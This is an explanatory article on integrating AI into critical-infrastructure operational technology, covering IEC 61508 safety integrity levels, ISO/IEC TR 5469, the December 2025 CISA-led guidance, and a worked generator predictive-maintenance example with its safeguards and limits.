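Government security agencies advise operators of power stations, waterworks and other critical infrastructure to use AI cautiously, with people checking its advice and conventional systems ready to take over. Least privilege, human oversight and continuous validation can each stop some of the AI's errors before they affect the equipment. They help much less when the AI fails to report a fault, because nobody receives a warning to check.

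*Operational technology* (OT) is the computing that monitors and controls physical equipment, such as the valves in a chemical plant or the gates of a dam.

### Equipment that exists to prevent accidents

Suppose a chemical plant has a tank that will burst if the pressure gets too high. An ordinary controller keeps the pressure steady, and a protective system acts if the controller fails. In an example from IEC (2022), a valve has to open within two seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar. A sensor measures the pressure, a small computer compares it with the limit, and the valve lets the pressure out. The *IEC61508 Guide* notes that the protective system may be separate from the ordinary controller, so that a fault in one does not disable the other.

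*Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on equipment like this responding correctly to its inputs. The general standard is IEC 61508, which industries such as nuclear power and machinery have adapted. Engineers estimate how often an accident would happen without protection and how often society would tolerate it. The ratio of the two is the factor by which the protective system has to reduce the risk. If the tank would otherwise kill someone every ten years, a valve that fails one time in 80 lowers the rate to one death in about 800 years.

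IEC 61508 has four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). The last column of the table applies the earlier 3/n rule for trials without a failure, at 95% confidence.

| Level | Risk reduction | Highest failure rate | Trials without a failure to show this |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10 to 100 times | 1 in 10 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 100 to 1,000 times | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
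| SIL 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

These rates apply to equipment that the plant needs only occasionally. For equipment that works continuously, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead.

Engineers can estimate how often parts wear out from records of similar parts. They cannot do this for a design mistake, such as a wrong pressure limit in the software, which will cause a failure every time the limit matters. IEC calls these *systematic failures*, and engineers try to prevent them by controlling how they write, review and test the requirements. IEC cites a UK Health and Safety Executive study of 34 incidents, in which the primary cause was the specification in 44% of cases and a change after the system entered service in another 20%. The sample is small, but both causes are a concern for machine learning, because a learned model has no complete written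 specification and may change every time its developers retrain it.

### Why learned models fit the standards badly

ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469 describes the difficulties. The Bureau of Indian Standards has republished it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

A programmer can write the instruction "open the valve at 2.6 bar", and a tester can check it. If a model learns from past records when to open the valve, those records replace the instruction, and the tester has no single line to check.

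In conventional software, engineers usually give each hazard its own safeguard and test the safeguards separately. A learned model stores everything it learns in the same parameters, so adding examples of blocked pipes to its training data may also change how it responds to a failed pump. Developers therefore have to test both responses again after adding the examples.

Testers of conventional software can check whether their tests have run every branch of the program, and each branch usually corresponds to some part of the task. A typical neural network, however, performs the same calculations on every input, so testers learn little about which situations it can handle by running all of them. Even a thoroughly tested model can become less reliable as conditions drift away from those it was trained on.

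Showing that a model is accurate enough may be harder than making it so. A model that missed 5% of dangerous pressure rises would be within the failure rate for SIL 1, but the engineers would need evidence that it missed so few under all the conditions the plant might meet, including those absent from its training data. They can test a simple valve by raising the pressure and seeing whether it opens, but for a model that combines readings from 50 sensors, they would have to decide which of an enormous number of combinations to try.

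### What TR 5469 and its successor propose

TR 5469 groups AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Class II technology needs extra methods, such as additional testing. For class III, ISO/IEC knew of no methods that would reduce the risk enough. Deep learning models are more likely to belong to class II or III.

The report also considers how the plant uses the technology. A model that decides by itself when to open the safety valve is at usage level A1. Level C is for models outside the protective system that can still affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the plant needs that system. At level D, the model is separated well enough that it cannot affect the protective system, so existing standards are sufficient even for class III.

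Suppose the valve fails once in every 150 uses and the plant needs it once every ten years. The tank would then burst about once in 1,500 years. Now suppose the company installs an AI system that saves energy by running the tank closer to its limit, so the plant needs the valve every year. The tank would then burst about once in 150 years, ten times as often, even though the valve is as reliable as before.

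TR 5469 provides information but sets no requirements. Its planned successor, the technical specification TS 22440, will set them. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 1 of TS 22440 as requirements for use alongside the existing functional safety standards. Part 3 will contain examples. The comment period for its committee draft closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

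IEC 61508 is also being revised. Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). According to BSI's notice of the draft, which has the same title as IEC's, the new edition will apply to class I software, and to class II software only in combination with TS 22440. If TS 22440 is not ready when the new edition appears, engineers who want to use a class II model in a protective system will have to wait for its requirements.

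### The December 2025 guidance

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary expert advice for companies that run critical infrastructure. Its four principles are to understand AI and its risks, consider whether AI suits the particular use, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and fail-safe mechanisms. The document reports no measured reduction in harm.

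The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because it may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. Better accuracy alone would not remove this objection, since engineers would still need a way to show how often the model fails. The agencies are less worried about office uses, such as analysing data exported from the plant.

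CISA and its partners also advise operators to work out in advance how an AI system can fail and how to bypass or replace it. Operators should set limits at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, and include these plans and limits in their existing safety and emergency procedures. The safe response depends on the equipment. Opening a valve makes a pressure tank safer, but switching off a generator could cut the power to a hospital.

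Manual control is a useful fallback only if the staff can still do it. The agencies warn that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. A plant could check whether its staff still have those skills by regularly running a shift with the AI switched off.

### From a generator's sensors to a repair

CISA and its partners give the example of a fictional company that wants to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days in advance. The company hopes to reduce downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The agencies' advice on networks, monitoring and human review can be combined as follows to trace a single reading from the sensor to the repair, although the agencies do not trace one themselves.

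Sensors record the generator's vibration, temperature and voltage. The plant sends copies of the readings to a separate system, where a model predicts how many days remain before a part fails. A program compares each prediction with earlier ones and flags any that are unusual. If the model recommends a repair, the recommendation goes through the plant's normal procedure for approving changes, and an engineer checks it against other sensors before anyone stops the generator. If the model performs worse than a limit set in advance, the plant returns to its fixed maintenance schedule.

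| Step | What it stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The plant sends data out and accepts no connections back | An intruder who takes over the AI system cannot use it to enter the plant's network | False readings still reach the model, and the intruder can steal the data |
| The model has read-only access | Neither a faulty model nor an intruder controlling it can change the generator's settings | Bad advice |
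| A program flags unusual predictions | A broken sensor or bad update that makes predictions jump | Errors that grow slowly or look plausible |
| An engineer checks recommendations against other sensors | False alarms, including those an attacker causes with false readings | Faults the model does not report, and automation bias |
| Repairs go through normal change approval | Unauthorised or badly timed shutdowns | A wrong recommendation that convinces everyone |
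| The plant stops using the model when its performance crosses a limit | Long-term reliance on a failing model | Harm that happens before anyone measures the decline |

The ordinary controller runs the generator throughout, so returning to the fixed schedule does not require a sudden handover. The generator's protective system also keeps working if the model fails, as long as that system has its own sensors and does not depend on the model's network.

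The only risk CISA and its partners list for this project is that bad predictions could lead the company to replace equipment too early. A missed fault may be much worse, because it can destroy the generator or injure someone nearby. The engineer's check does not help when the model misses a fault, because there is no recommendation to check.

Suppose ten faults a year develop in a company's generators. Scheduled inspections find six of them, and the other four cause breakdowns. A model that finds eight would leave two breakdowns, and using both would leave about one, if their misses are unrelated. The company might decide to accept one extra breakdown a year so it can drop the inspections. But if the model gradually gets worse and finds only three faults a year, the company will have seven breakdowns instead of the three or so it would have had with inspections.

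The model in this example probably belongs at usage level C in TR 5469, because the protective system may have to handle the consequences of any fault the model misses. The more inspections the company drops, the more its safety depends on the model. The company could keep the full inspection schedule for the first year and count the faults that inspectors find in generators the model classified as healthy before deciding how many inspections to drop.

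Generator failures are rare, so the program that flags unusual predictions may flag a correct warning that a generator is about to fail. Engineers should check the generator when a prediction is flagged, and should not let the program discard the prediction.

Slow errors are harder to notice. If the model's overestimate of a part's remaining life grows by one day each week, no single prediction will stand out, but after 31 weeks the error will be larger than the 30 days' warning the company wanted. A CyberScoop commentary on the guidance gives a similar example from oil refineries, where ageing equipment can make a model's predicted failure thresholds too low. It recommends that operators check the model regularly for as long as they use the equipment.

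An attacker could also hide a fault by sending the model normal-looking readings. The engineer might discover this with a handheld vibration meter, but would need a reason to use it. Occasional checks on generators that appear healthy can therefore reveal attacks as well as model errors.

### When the AI adjusts the controls

When an AI system changes a plant's settings directly, a wrong output can take effect with little delay. Smart Industry's *Where AI belongs in OT and why secure integration matters* notes that the safety implications are very different when AI gives engineers recommendations to review. CISA and its partners warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and advise companies to limit active control by AI when no person is involved.

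Suppose the pressure tank's ordinary controller never raises the pressure by more than 0.1 bar a second. If the pressure passes 2.6 bar and the valve takes two seconds to open, the pressure reaches about 2.8 bar before the valve is open. An AI controller that can raise the pressure by 0.5 bar a second would take it to 3.6 bar in those two seconds. If the tank can withstand only 3 bar, it may burst even though the valve opened on time. An operator who needs 30 seconds to notice an alarm and respond would be far too late.

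ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes several ways to design such a system. Conventional software can limit what the model does, for example by blocking any command to raise the pressure faster than 0.1 bar a second. This is a form of least privilege, and it also protects against an intruder who cannot change the limit. But if the limits are very tight, the AI controller will behave much like the old one, and the company will gain little by installing it.

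Another option is a monitor that switches to a conventional controller when the readings differ from the training data or the model's commands look dangerous. The monitor has to switch early because a rising pressure or a spinning turbine does not stop at once. If it waits until the plant reaches its limit, the conventional controller may no longer be able to bring the plant back under control.

The company could also have several models vote on each command, but models trained on the same records may all miss the same rare fault.

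CISA and its partners suggest bringing in a person when the plant crosses a safety threshold, another sensor gives a conflicting reading or the equipment changes state. That could work at a reservoir, where the water level may take hours to become dangerous. The AI system could make small changes to the gates by itself but need an operator's approval for large ones. Some of the same agencies gave similar advice for AI agents in May 2026. For the pressure tank, human approval would be too slow to prevent an accident, so the company would have to rely on automatic limits and the valve.

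### Objections from industry

Some specialists doubt that plants are ready for AI. *AI creates new security risks for OT networks, warns NSA*, an article on the guidance, quotes the specialist Maesschalck, who expects AI projects to fail unless companies first fix older problems. According to the article, some OT devices cannot supply enough data, and many companies lack a full list of their equipment, so it is hard for them to predict how a new system will interact with what they already have. The generator project would face both problems before anyone trained a model.

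Rob Demain, head of the British security company e2e-assure, argues in Industrial News' *CISA sets AI red lines for OT* that industry is far from able to secure AI in office systems, "let alone OT". He also worries that staff will let AI recommendations override manual checks. His company sells security services, so it has an interest in emphasising the danger, but the studies of automation bias give this concern some support. Companies with something to sell, including the security firms Fortinet and Darktrace, also contributed to the guidance, according to CISA's acknowledgements.

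The guidance is also vague where an engineer would need a number. In the generator example, the agencies say false alarms should be "rare", but not how rare. They advise companies to set thresholds for abandoning the AI without explaining how to choose them. They could hardly give one figure for dams, refineries and power grids, but a company could follow the advice fully and still choose a limit that is far too loose. IEC 61508 is more demanding because it ties the required failure rate to the risk.

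Operators may also find the advice expensive, because it calls for separate test equipment, logs of the AI's inputs and outputs, staff training and regular reviews. Secure versions of the protocols that plant equipment uses to communicate already exist, but Industrial News' *CISA flags OT comms barriers for operators* (2026) reports that adoption is uneven because operators bear the cost, complexity and operational risk. The same could happen with safeguards for AI, especially at small waterworks with few engineers.

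A company that cannot afford the safeguards can often do without the AI. CISA and its partners advise operators to consider first whether an established technology would meet their needs. An alarm that sounds when the generator's vibration exceeds a fixed limit might give less than 30 days' warning, but engineers can test it in an afternoon and do not need to retrain it.
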